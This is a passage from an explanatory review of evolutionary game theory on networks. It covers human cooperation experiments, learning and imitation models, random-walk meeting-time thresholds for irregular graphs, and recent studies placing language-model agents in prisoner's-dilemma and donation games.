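Everyone in the Leganés experiment had eight neighbours, so the number of cooperating neighbours always determined the share. The data therefore cannot show which of the two people responded to. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, showed that whether degree (how many neighbours a person has) matters depends on whether people respond to the number or the share.

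Mittal and colleagues start with players who ignore their neighbours. Based on the reshuffled Leganés data, such players switch from cooperation to defection 51% of the time and back 20.2% of the time. The share of cooperators settles where the switches in the two directions balance, at 0.202/(0.202 + 0.510), or 28.4%. They then add the neighbours' influence as a small correction, which they can calculate for any network because the players' choices are independent before the correction.

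If players respond to the share of cooperating neighbours, the correction is 6.9 percentage points on every network, and cooperation is about 35%. If they respond to the number, the correction is 2.2 points plus 0.6 points per neighbour. Cooperation is then about 33% with four neighbours and 35% with eight. (The slope of 0.6 seems slightly too high, as the switching rates they list imply about 0.4.)

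Even in the second version, degree has too small an effect for the experiments to detect. The effect is also in the opposite direction from the b/c > k rule, because more neighbours mean more encouragement and therefore more cooperation. Neither version can explain why people in the 2014 experiments did better with few neighbours, unless their habits changed with the payoffs or the number of neighbours.

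The same method applies to imitators who switch strategy at random very often, as the German students did. Mittal and colleagues found that, for pairwise comparison under weak selection, σ on a regular graph becomes (k − 1)/(k + 1), or 0.6 with four neighbours. Selection then never favours cooperation in a donation game, because the random switching prevents clusters from forming and a defector still profits from the cooperator it compares itself with.

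### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

People can imitate success only if they know how well others did, so an experimenter can test for imitation by withholding that information. Kirchkamp and Nagel had withheld only part of it. Some of their players saw each neighbour's payoff, while others saw only the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. This difference had no effect, but players who know the averages can still copy the more successful strategy.

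In Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment in Brussels, players in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, while players in four groups saw only the choices. The distribution of cooperation across players was similar in both conditions (p = 0.60), but individual decisions differed. The table gives the probability, calculated from their regression, that a player switched strategy.

| Neighbour's payoff minus own | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
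|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 24% | 18% |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| +10 points | 35% | 44% |

The middle column confirms that payoff gaps can predict switching among people who cannot see the gaps. These people can respond to their own earnings and their neighbours' choices, which are related to the gap. But the relationship between the gap and switching was more than twice as strong when players saw the payoffs, which suggests that some of them used that information.

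This is the best evidence that people imitate success on a network. However, the regression treats about 7,200 decisions as independent, even though they came from nine groups whose members influenced one another. Grujić and Lenaerts add that seeing a neighbour earn more may provoke an emotional reaction rather than a deliberate attempt to copy.

Players in both conditions were also moody. In another regression, having cooperated in the previous round raised the probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, and each cooperating neighbour raised it by about 3. Grujić and Lenaerts note that imitation and moodiness are hard to tell apart using such figures. Imitators with many cooperating neighbours would also repeat their last choice, whether to cooperate or defect, because cooperators in that position earn well and defectors earn even more.

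Montero-Porras and colleagues reanalysed these data and found no significant difference between the conditions in how players divided payoffs between themselves and others (p = 0.62). Showing payoffs may therefore change when people switch without changing how generous they are overall.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

A person can also learn from success without looking at anyone else. In the 1950s, the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller described learning as a rise in the probability of repeating an action after a good result and a fall after a bad one. Ezaki and Masuda applied a version of this model to the donation game on rings.

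Each player has a probability p of intending to cooperate and an aspiration level A. After a round with an average payoff of r per neighbour, the player calculates a stimulus,

s = tanh[β(r − A)],

which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the payoff exceeds the aspiration. (β sets how sensitive players are to payoffs.) If a cooperator is satisfied, p moves towards 1 by a fraction s of the remaining distance. If a cooperator is disappointed, p moves towards 0 by the fraction |s|. For defectors the directions are reversed. Players also do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time.

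Take Ezaki and Masuda's values of β = 0.2 and A = 1, with b = 6, c = 1 and two neighbours. For a player who starts with p = 50%, the intended probability of cooperating in the next round becomes:

| Cooperating neighbours | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | 31% | 60% | 83% |
| After defecting | 60% | 31% | 12% |

This is moody conditional cooperation, even though players only compare their own payoff with a target. Either choice pays more when neighbours cooperate, so both cooperators and defectors become more likely to repeat what they did. The pattern doesn't require meeting the same people again, which fits the results from the German students with shuffled neighbours but not those from the shuffled phase in Leganés.

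In the model, keeping the same neighbours also affects cooperation. If two neighbours cooperate, each raises the other's payoff, so both become more likely to cooperate with each other in the next round. Shuffling neighbours spreads these rewards over people who may not be cooperating. Having many neighbours also weakens this effect, because one neighbour's choice changes a player's average payoff by b/k, where k is the number of neighbours. With b = 6, that is 3 points for two neighbours and 1 point for six.

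A low benefit removes the reward for mutual cooperation. If b = 2, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 1 point per neighbour, which equals the aspiration level, so p does not rise.

In simulations with 100 players, Ezaki and Masuda found more cooperation with fixed than with shuffled neighbours when b/c was 6 and each player had two neighbours. The difference shrank as they added neighbours. When b/c was 2, the difference was small regardless of the number of neighbours. Where fixed neighbours increased cooperation, cooperators were also more likely to have cooperating neighbours, as in the 2014 experiments.

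This resembles the pattern that Rand and colleagues found, but Ezaki and Masuda tried only two ratios, so it does not test the b/c > k threshold. The result also depends on the payoffs themselves, not just their ratio. In the Chinese ring experiment of 2018, b/c was 2 and fixed neighbours greatly increased cooperation. Players earned 2 points per neighbour from mutual cooperation, which would have exceeded an aspiration of 1. The model could therefore fit that experiment too, but mainly because a modeller can choose the aspiration level.

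A rule based on aspiration can produce a network effect without contradicting the 2015 theorem that aspiration updating favours the same strategy on every regular graph. The theorem concerns the long run under weak selection, where players switch almost at random. Ezaki and Masuda's players respond strongly to payoffs and carry their probabilities over from round to round, and the simulations cover at most 50 rounds.

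### Looking ahead

Dercole and colleagues object to imitation because, on a network, copying a more successful neighbour can lower a player's own payoff. Suppose a cooperator pays c = 1 for each neighbour and gives each one b = 3. A cooperator with six neighbours, five of them cooperators, earns 15 − 6 = 9. Its sixth neighbour is a defector with four neighbours, and earns 3 because only this cooperator cooperates with it. If the defector copies the cooperator, its payoff falls to 3 − 4 = −1. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) also considers imitation less plausible when players have different partners, and models people who revise their strategies by introspection.

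In Dercole and colleagues' forward-looking model, a player who considers only the next round always defects, because the immediate saving is certain and any loss of cooperation comes later. With an unlimited horizon, a player with m cooperating neighbours out of k prefers to cooperate if

b/c > 1 + (k/m) × q/(1 − q).

Here q is the long-run probability that a steady defector exploits a steady cooperator the next time they meet. It depends on how long cooperators stop playing with someone who has exploited them. If players reconsider their strategies in 5% of rounds and cooperators time their pauses accordingly, q is about 0.20.

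The ratio b/c must exceed 2.0 when one of four neighbours cooperates, and 3.1 when one of eight does. When half the neighbours cooperate, it must exceed 1.5 whatever the degree. A player's decision depends on the share of cooperating neighbours, as in the work of Mittal and colleagues. Degree still matters because cooperation has to spread to players with only one cooperating neighbour, and one neighbour is a smaller share of eight than of four.

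Dercole and colleagues use the model to argue what sensible people could do, rather than to describe what players did. They took the idea of two moods from the experiments but did not base the planning rule on data or try to fit any particular experiment.

### Rules that fit both kinds of experiment

Any proposed rule must explain why cooperation was similar on different networks from 2007 to 2012, and why fixed neighbours helped cooperation in 2014. Always copying the best-paid neighbour doesn't fit the data, since it would have led to almost complete cooperation or none in Leganés. Imitation combined with frequent random choices is compatible with the null results. It can also explain the 2014 result if people make fewer random choices when the payoffs favour cooperation. People did make fewer, but imitation theory doesn't explain why.

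Moody conditional cooperation describes individual choices in several experiments and explains why cooperation levels were similar across networks. If its probabilities are fixed, however, it cannot explain the 2014 results, because neither payoffs nor having fixed neighbours would then affect cooperation. It needs a theory of what determines the probabilities.

Bush-Mosteller learning is the most promising single rule of those considered here. It generates the moody pattern and makes fixed neighbours matter when the benefit is high and neighbours are few. But Ezaki and Masuda compared general patterns and did not fit individual decisions. They also simulated only the donation game on rings, so it is unknown whether the same parameters would reproduce the decline of cooperation in Aragón. A rule based only on one's own payoff also cannot explain why players in Brussels reacted more strongly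 to payoff gaps they could see. People may well combine learning from their own results with some imitation.

The information experimenters gave players is unlikely to explain why only some experiments found a network effect. Rand and colleagues regarded hidden earnings as one obstacle to cooperation in earlier studies. But students in Germany, in Leganés and at Yale all saw their neighbours' earnings, and only those at Yale showed a lasting increase in cooperation when their neighbours were fixed. In Brussels, showing payoffs did not raise cooperation and might even have lowered it, since players could see that defectors usually earned more. That experiment is inconclusive, because imitation theory predicted little cooperation at those payoffs in either condition.

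A better test would repeat the Yale experiment with and without information about neighbours' payoffs. Hiding these payoffs should reduce cooperation if imitation sustains it, but not if people learn from their own payoffs. Random bonuses could then distinguish learning from reciprocity, because a bonus makes a learner more likely to repeat the last choice but does not affect someone who responds only to neighbours' behaviour. Zhou and colleagues suggest a different test, in which players can request information during the game and researchers record whose payoffs they ask to see.

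## 2017 to 2026: networks on which players differ in their number of neighbours

Most of the exact results so far assume that everyone has the same number of neighbours, but in real social networks some people have many more than others. In 2017 Benjamin Allen and colleagues published *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, which gives the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation on any network under death-birth updating and weak selection. This ratio can depend strongly on how the network is connected. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues proved that under aspiration updating, selection favours the same strategy on every network, whether or not all players have the same number of neighbours.

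### What changes when degrees differ

On a star, one player, the hub, is linked to all the others, the leaves, which are linked only to the hub. Suppose that a star has ten leaves, payoffs have no influence, and players update by death-birth. When a leaf dies, its replacement always adopts the hub's strategy, whereas when the hub dies, its replacement adopts the strategy of a randomly chosen leaf. A new strategy therefore has a 50% chance of taking over the star if it starts at the hub and a 5% chance if it starts at a given leaf. Allen and colleagues note that, in general, these chances are proportional to degree under death-birth updating and inversely proportional to it under birth-death updating. On a regular graph, every position has the same chance, 1/N.

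How players count their payoffs also matters more when they differ in their number of neighbours. On a regular graph, averaging payoffs over neighbours instead of adding them up divides every player's payoff by the same number. On a star whose hub has ten neighbours, it divides the hub's payoff by ten and leaves the others unchanged. Allen and colleagues used averages in their main model.

### Meeting times

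Like Chen's proof for regular graphs, the 2017 result relies on tracing strategies back in time. Without payoffs, players copy random neighbours, so tracing a player's strategy back gives a random walk on the network. If the walks from two players meet, both strategies come from the same source, so they are identical.

The meeting time of the two players measures how long this takes. Two walkers start on the network, one on each player. At each step, a coin toss picks one walker, which moves to a random neighbour. The meeting time is the expected number of steps until the walkers meet.

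When a single cooperator starts in a random position among defectors, two players have different strategies at a given moment only if their walkers, followed back to the start, have not met and one of them ends at the original cooperator. Allen and colleagues showed that the expected number of updates during which the two players differ, before one strategy takes over, equals their meeting time. Players with a short meeting time therefore have the same strategy most of the time.

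Let tₙ be the average meeting time between the two ends of an n-step random walk that starts at each player with a probability proportional to degree. For neighbours this is t₁. Let T be the expected number of updates until one strategy takes over. A cooperator pays c for all of this time, and its neighbours share its strategy for T − t₁, so over the whole process it earns

−cT + b(T − t₁).

Under death-birth updating, it competes for vacant places with players two steps away. Such a player cooperates for T − t₂, and that player's own neighbours, who are three steps from the first cooperator, cooperate for T − t₃. The competitor earns

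−c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

Selection favours cooperation if the first amount is larger than the second. T cancels, which leaves

b(t₃ − t₁) > c·t₂.

To check this on a regular graph, one needs to know how tₙ grows with n. Allen and colleagues derived a formula for this from the remeeting time, which is how long two walkers who start at the same player and then move independently take to meet again. On a regular graph the remeeting time is N on average, and if an n-step walk returns to its start with the same probability rₙ for every player, the formula becomes

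tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + N·rₙ − 1.

The probability that a walk ends where it started is 1 after zero steps, 0 after one step and 1/k after two steps. Starting from t₀ = 0, this gives t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ − t₁ = N/k − 2. The ratio b/c must therefore exceed (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), the threshold Taylor and colleagues found in 2007.

Players on a regular graph can have different remeeting times, although Allen and colleagues write that the time is N for every player. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, 2026) gives a counterexample, the Frucht graph, on which everyone has three neighbours but no two positions are equivalent. The threshold for regular graphs is still correct, because the two-step return probability is 1/k for everyone and only the average remeeting time matters. On an irregular graph, a player's two-step return probability is the average of 1/k over that player's neighbours.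 Both this probability and the remeeting time vary from player to player, so the threshold depends on how the two vary together across the network.

### Stars, groups and close partners

On a star, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. When a leaf dies, the hub fills its place without competition. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. They have all received the same from the hub, so cooperating leaves have lower payoffs than defecting leaves, by the cost of cooperating. The meeting times give the same result. Any walk with an odd number of steps has the hub at one end and a leaf at the other, so t₃ equals t₁ and the benefit drops out of the condition.

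Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to 2.5, or to about 2.7 if each star has ten leaves. Leaves can copy only their own hub, so if one hub cooperates and the other defects, each is soon surrounded by leaves that do the same. When either hub dies, its leaves compete with the other hub for the vacant place. Players in the cooperating star earn about b − c per neighbour, while those in the defecting star earn almost nothing.

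When the hubs of many large stars are all linked to one another, the threshold falls to 1.5, which is below the average of two neighbours per player. When the leaves of a single large star are linked in pairs instead, the threshold is 8. It is about 15 if that star has only ten leaves, and with four leaves no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour cooperation.

Joining separate groups can also allow selection to favour cooperation. Five people who all interact with one another form a well-mixed population, in which selection never favours cooperation. If two such groups are joined by very weak ties, a cooperating group can do better than a defecting one, and Allen and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 16. If the groups have four and six members, the threshold is about 28, and if they have three and seven, no ratio is enough. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution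 of cooperation* (2018) applied the same method to other networks that do not favour cooperation by themselves.

The formula allows links of different strength, where players with a stronger link interact and copy each other more often. Suppose everyone in a large population has five neighbours. If all links are equally strong, the threshold is 5. If each player has one close partner whose link is ten times as strong as each of the other four, the threshold falls to 1.9. Cooperators then give most of their help to one partner, who probably also cooperates and gives most of their own help in return.

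Allen and colleagues generated 1.3 million irregular networks of 100 to 150 players. On 71% of them, cooperation could be favoured if the benefit-to-cost ratio was high enough, and the threshold was always above the average degree. But networks with the same average degree had very different thresholds. Some networks of six players even have identical lists of degrees but different thresholds, so the players' degrees alone don't determine the threshold.

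### Averages and totals

Under pairwise comparison, a player's competitors are direct neighbours. If payoffs are averages, the same reasoning as before gives the condition

b(t₂ − t₁) > c·t₁.

A one-step walk never returns to its start, so t₂ is one less than t₁ on any network. The left side is therefore −b, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Zhou and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2021, extending the null result for regular graphs to all networks.

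This does not hold if players add up their payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues studied a "rich club", in which a few central players are linked to everyone and the rest are linked only to those few. With six central players and very many others, pairwise comparison favours cooperation in the donation game when b/c exceeds 23.

They also considered cooperators who incur a single cost c and divide a single benefit b equally among their neighbours. On a regular graph, this only rescales the costs and benefits. In the rich club, the threshold approaches zero as the number of outer players grows, so selection can favour an act whose cost exceeds the total benefit to its recipients.

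Cooperation of this kind can produce very unequal payoffs. If the club has six central and 100 outer players, all of whom cooperate, with b = 3 and c = 1, each central player earns about 49 and each outer player loses about 0.8. The outer players would be better off if nobody cooperated, although cooperation raises the total payoff.

### Thresholds on real networks

Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for several real networks. One consists of 5,253 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running medical study in Massachusetts, linked to their relatives, friends and coworkers. Participants have 6.5 contacts on average, and b/c must exceed 8.0. In a Facebook network of 4,039 users with an average of 44 friends, b/c must exceed 48.5.

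These figures depend on what counts as a link. For wild asses, a network that links every pair researchers ever saw together is so dense that it behaves like a well-mixed population. The same data yield a network that can favour cooperation if links between animals that often associate are given much more weight than the others.

The calculation used to be slow for large networks. A network of 1,000 players has about 500,000 pairs, and each pair's meeting time depends on those of other pairs. With the simplest exact method, doubling the number of players multiplies the work by 64. McAvoy reduced this factor to 16 in practice, and to little more than 8 in theory. A fast standard method could solve the equations if they didn't require each player's meeting time with themselves to be zero. McAvoy's algorithm first finds one correction per player that enforces this requirement, then applies the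 standard method.

Memory had been another obstacle. Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2026 review that a personal laptop could not handle networks of about 1,000 players. McAvoy used a laptop to calculate the critical ratios of eight Facebook networks with 762 to 2,312 users, and each network took minutes. The average number of friends per user ranged from 39 to 83 across the networks. Regular networks with sizes and degrees in these ranges would have critical ratios between about 40 and 106.

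McAvoy also tested whether degrees alone explain the threshold of an email network of 986 people, who had about 33 contacts on average. The algorithm was fast enough to compare this network with 100 rewired versions, in which everyone kept the same number of contacts but was connected to different people. The original network's threshold was about 5% higher than those of all the rewired versions, whether players donated separately to each neighbour or divided a fixed donation among them. On a regular graph, rewiring would not have changed the threshold. The effect is small compared with the differences between stars, and one network is not enough to tell whether real social ties generally make cooperation harder.

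The 2017 result also affects the interpretation of the Aragón experiment. For the network with hubs, Rand and colleagues compared Q* = 5.67 with the average degree of 3.13, but the average degree doesn't determine the threshold on an irregular network. Allen and colleagues found that on many networks the threshold is approximated reasonably well by the average degree of a random player's random neighbour, which is larger because hubs are neighbours of many people. For the distribution of degrees in Aragón, it is about 4.6 if the links are otherwise random. Averaged payoffs are appropriate here, since the pupils saw their neighbours' earnings adjusted for differences in degree. Q* therefore exceeds the threshold by much less than the original comparison suggested, but death-birth updating still favours cooperation on this network, where cooperation fell to about 30% in the experiment.

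### Players who compare themselves with their neighbours

In all these models, a player's success depends only on their own payoff. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, changed this by adding λ times the average payoff of the player's neighbours. If λ is positive, having successful neighbours makes a player more likely to be copied. If λ is negative, players do well by earning more than the people around them. When everyone has the same λ, the threshold for b/c under death-birth updating becomes

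[t₂ + λ(t₃ − t₁)]/[t₃ − t₁ + λ(t₄ − t₂)],

provided that the denominator is positive. The new term t₄ depends on whether a three-step walk can return to its start, which requires triangles. Comparison therefore makes the arrangement of links matter even on regular graphs. The formula gives these thresholds for 50 players with four neighbours each:

| | λ = −0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
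| Graph without triangles | 8.1 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Ring with two neighbours on either side | 14.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

When λ is positive, part of what a cooperator gives its neighbours raises its own success. When λ is negative, helping neighbours makes the cooperator appear less successful. Triangles in the network strengthen both effects.

When no players compared themselves with others, Xiong and colleagues found a threshold of 5.1 on a scale-free network of 50 players with about four neighbours on average, slightly above the 4.6 for a regular graph. Hubs therefore made cooperation a little harder, unlike in the 2005 scale-free simulations, where hubs gained influence by adding up payoffs. When only one player compared themselves with others, the effect on the threshold was roughly proportional to that player's number of neighbours.

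Xiong and colleagues also searched for the mixture of λ values that lowers the threshold most. On a network of 410 people in an office, the threshold fell from 15.2 to 0.34, and on six other networks it fell below 0.25. But the average λ in these mixtures ranged from 31 to 237, so a player's success depended far more on their neighbours' payoffs than on their own. Nobody has shown that people compare themselves in this way, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fit λ to behavioural data.

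### Aspiration on every network

Unlike these thresholds, the weak-selection condition for aspiration updating is the same on every network. The condition is a + b > c + d, where a, b, c and d are here the entries of the payoff matrix. Wu and Zhou proved it in 2018 for regular networks only, although their simulations suggested that it held more widely. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues proved it for all networks, including those whose links differ in strength.

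The main difficulty was that a small bias in one player's choices might affect the population more if that player has many neighbours. This happens when players copy their neighbours, because a hub's strategy spreads to its neighbours and from them to others. Ruling out such an effect requires following a single switch of strategy through all later states of the population, and N players can form 2ᴺ patterns of strategies, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 players.

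Aspiration updating simplifies the calculation because players switch independently of one another at zero selection intensity. The calculation therefore splits into N separate ones, each about a single player who moves between two strategies. A switch to A raises that player's future use of A and nobody else's. The size of the increase depends on how readily the player switches, but not on their links. As on regular graphs, half of each player's partners use A on average. Adding up the effects of weak selection gives one term per player, and each term is a positive number times a + b − c − d. Selection therefore biases all players towards the same strategy, even if they differ in degree, aspiration and switching function.

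Zhou and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 players with an average of six neighbours on random, regular and scale-free networks. They also varied the strength of the links. With b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, A should become the more common strategy when a exceeds 6, and it did in every case. On all 112 possible networks of six players, the critical value stayed the same even when each player used a different switching function. Under imitation, giving a single player a different function was enough to change the critical value.

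A player's number of neighbours can still affect how often that player cooperates. In the donation game with a cost of 1, a selection intensity of 0.01 and payoffs summed over a player's games, a player with two neighbours cooperates 49.75% of the time and a player with 20 neighbours 47.5%. Both figures are below half, so selection favours defection for both players. Linking two stars can make selection favour cooperation under death-birth updating, but it does not do so here.

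In the donation game with averaged payoffs, pairwise comparison also favours defection on every network, but in other games it can favour a different strategy from aspiration updating. On a large star, t₁ is about 3, so σ is about 1/2 for pairwise comparison. In the stag hunt with a = 5, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1, aspiration updating favours A, but pairwise comparison on the star favours B because σa + b, about 2.5, is less than c + σd, about 3.5.

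### Strong selection, memory and changing links

The proofs for death-birth and aspiration updating both require weak selection. Allen and colleagues found that their formula remained accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%. No efficient method can work on all networks and at every strength of selection unless a large class of problems that mathematicians believe to be hard turns out to be easy. Zhou and colleagues warn that their condition may fail when payoffs strongly influence decisions, as payoffs apparently did among the German students.

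The strategies in these models are also simpler than the ones people use. Players either cooperate or defect with all their neighbours until they next update, regardless of what a particular neighbour did. The theorems therefore leave out reciprocity, which may explain part of the advantage of fixed neighbours in the 2014 experiments.

Both results also assume that the network never changes, whereas people outside the laboratory can drop partners who defect. Wang and colleagues list several studies that extend meeting times to changing networks, but the extensions need a new derivation for each way links can change. A walker that traces a strategy back in time has to follow the links that existed when each player copied, and those links may no longer exist.

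## 2025 and 2026: language models in the same experiments

Since 2025, researchers have repeated several of these experiments using, instead of people, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One reason is that models cost less than paid participants, so experimenters could try far more networks and payoffs if models behaved like people. The other is that companies increasingly use models as agents that negotiate or buy things for people, so how a network of models behaves matters even if it differs from a network of people.

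Each player in these experiments is a separate copy of a model. Before every round, the copy receives a written prompt that describes the game and usually what the neighbours did, and it replies with a choice.

### The 2014 rings with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Jin Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) repeated both 2014 ring experiments with language models in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*. (Jin Han is not the Han of the fairness experiment.) In the 2014 experiments, people with fixed neighbours had kept cooperating if b/c exceeded k. The players were now GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. The prompts contained the original instructions and told the models to imitate a human. One experiment had groups of 8, with two neighbours each and a b/c of 6. The other had groups of 25 and combined two, four or six neighbours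 with b/c values of 2, 4 and 6. Han and colleagues ran each condition five times.

GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition. It often switched between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next, which people did not do. In the groups of 8, GPT-4 cooperated more when neighbours were shuffled than when they were fixed, the opposite of the human result.

In the larger groups, GPT-4 cooperated often when it had two neighbours and b/c was above k, and much less when it had more neighbours and b/c was at or below k. The paper describes this inconsistently. According to one passage, GPT-4 tends to cooperate whenever b/c is at least k, but according to another, neither model is very sensitive to the ratio or the number of neighbours. If the first is right, players can roughly follow the b/c > k rule on fixed networks even though keeping the same neighbours does not help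 them, which only a shuffled control can reveal.

Han and colleagues also tested single agents with four neighbours, all of whom cooperated for five rounds. GPT-4 cooperated often during those rounds but almost never after three of the four began to defect. GPT-4 therefore responded to its neighbours' choices, but this was not enough to make fixed neighbours an advantage.

### The 2012 networks with open-weight models

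Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues placed nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the lattice from the Aragón experiment. In the prompts, they called the choices green and brown and told the agents to maximise their own earnings. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which strongly affected the agents' behaviour.

Average cooperation varied widely between models. Llama 4, from Meta, came closest to people, so the researchers also ran it on the heterogeneous network and with shuffled neighbours, using the original sequence of links. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

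| | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Lattice, shuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Heterogeneous, shuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

With fixed neighbours, Llama 4 reproduced the main human result of similar cooperation on the two networks. Its cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. It matched people less closely with shuffled neighbours. Its averages on the two networks differed by 12 points, compared with 3 for people, and shuffling raised its cooperation on the heterogeneous network instead of lowering it. Experience may explain part of this, since the pupils had already played 51 rounds when the shuffling began, whereas the agents had access only to the previous round.

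The agents on the lattice were also much more alike than people. If every player cooperated at random with a probability of 29.1%, chance would produce a spread of 6.4 points over 51 rounds. Llama 4's spread was barely larger, while people's was about two and a half times the chance level. The agents differed more from one another on the heterogeneous network, perhaps because they had different numbers of neighbours.

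The agents differed most from people in how they responded to their neighbours. For each share of cooperating neighbours, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the probability that people and agents would cooperate. On the fixed lattice, these probabilities differed by an average of 39 percentage points after a player had cooperated and 22 after a player had defected. After defection, the agents' probability of cooperating also changed with the share of cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the 39-point gap to 25 points.

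### The same average from different rules

Errors this large can cancel out in the average. Suppose that people cooperate 59% of the time after cooperating and 24% of the time after defecting, while a model's agents do so 20% and 46% of the time. These probabilities also differ by 39 and 22 points, yet cooperation settles at about 37% in both populations, because at that level as many players switch to cooperation as switch away from it. The people in this example tend to repeat their last choice, while the agents tend to change it.

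Neither rule depends on the neighbours, so each produces 37% cooperation on any network. As in the human experiments, someone who found 37% on both a lattice and a network with hubs could not tell which rule the players followed.

Researchers can measure a language model's decision rule directly by asking for its choice in every possible situation. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this for a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asking each model 50 times what it would do after each outcome of the previous round. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In games of at least ten rounds, every pairing of the models cooperated throughout, so all five had the same average cooperation rate.

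Their responses to defection differed. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated after each of the other outcomes. The last column, calculated from these probabilities, gives the average time that two copies of a model would need to return to mutual cooperation if one of them defected once by accident.

| | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Rounds to recover |
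|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never |
| Llama 3.3 | 26% | 98% | 56% | 3.9 |

Two copies of GPT-4o would defect forever, and two copies of Claude would take turns defecting. The fifth model, GPT-5, behaved much like Claude but cooperated only about half the time after exploiting its partner. These models would therefore cooperate at very different rates on a network where players sometimes make mistakes, although their records without mistakes are the same.

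The rules also depend on the prompt, so each result applies to a model given a particular set of instructions. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost every time.

### Fixed and changing partners

Some models do not respond to the prospect of being rewarded later by the same partner. Pal and colleagues varied the probability that the game would end after each round from 1% to 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the end became more likely, but Claude and Llama followed the same rules whatever the probability.

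*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds with either a fixed partner or changing partners. The payoffs matched a donation game with b/c = 3, plus 1 point per round. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Two players can't form clusters, so keeping the same partner can make this much difference without a network.

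None of the models had a similar gap. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. However, Gao and Raffo apparently ran each model only once per condition. They also told one agent that its opponent would change and paired it with an agent that had no memory, rather than shuffling a group of players. The change in Phi's cooperation could therefore come from the opponent's missing memory or from chance.

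### Hubs and the number of neighbours

The human experiment on a network with hubs left open whether hubs could influence others if they behaved differently from everyone else. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) tested this with 50 copies of a small Llama model. Each copy's prompt assigned it one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Unlike people in the network experiments, the copies could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another.

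On a scale-free network, average cooperation was 43.8% when personalities were assigned at random, 67.5% when the five best-connected agents had a cooperative personality, and 28.0% when those five had an uncooperative one. The often-quoted rise from 28% to 67% compares two opposite interventions. Giving the best-connected agents a cooperative personality raised cooperation by about 24 points over random assignment.

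The hubs' own choices explain some of the difference. If the five hubs had about ten links each, they would make about a quarter of all choices. In games between pairs, agents with "feeling" personalities, like the cooperative hubs, cooperated 76% of the time, and agents with "thinking" personalities, like the uncooperative hubs, cooperated 22% of the time. Changing only the hubs' choices would then shift average cooperation by about 14 points. The difference was almost 40 points, so the other agents must have responded too. Each agent saw how much its neighbours had cooperated, and cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when Qiu removed this information. Removing the record of past play with each partner had little effect.

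Qiu also reports more cooperation on a regular network than on small-world ones and attributes this to clustering, which supposedly protects groups of cooperators. The paper's measurements contradict this explanation, because the regular network had a clustering coefficient of 0.09, while the small-world network with few shortcuts had one of 0.34 and slightly less cooperation.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Eight agents played a donation game with b/c = 2 and could add and drop links. In groups that mixed four models, Gemma 3 cooperated 44% of the time when the network started as a small world, 53% when it started as scale-free and 81% when it started as random. Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time on all three. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation to the random structure. But the agents started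 with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free one and 2.5 on the random one. Having fewer neighbours could explain the result equally well.

The Leganés data could not show whether players respond to the number or the proportion of cooperating neighbours. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this for a small Mistral model in a different task, deciding whether to share a political post. The model shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The proportion was the same in both cases, so the number of contacts mattered.

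Baumann and Starnini then used the measured responses to predict how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents. The predictions were accurate when they took the number of contacts into account but wrong when they used an average response for each share, with larger errors on networks with hubs. Here, too, predicting behaviour on a new network required knowing the rule in detail.

### Newer models and selection by payoff

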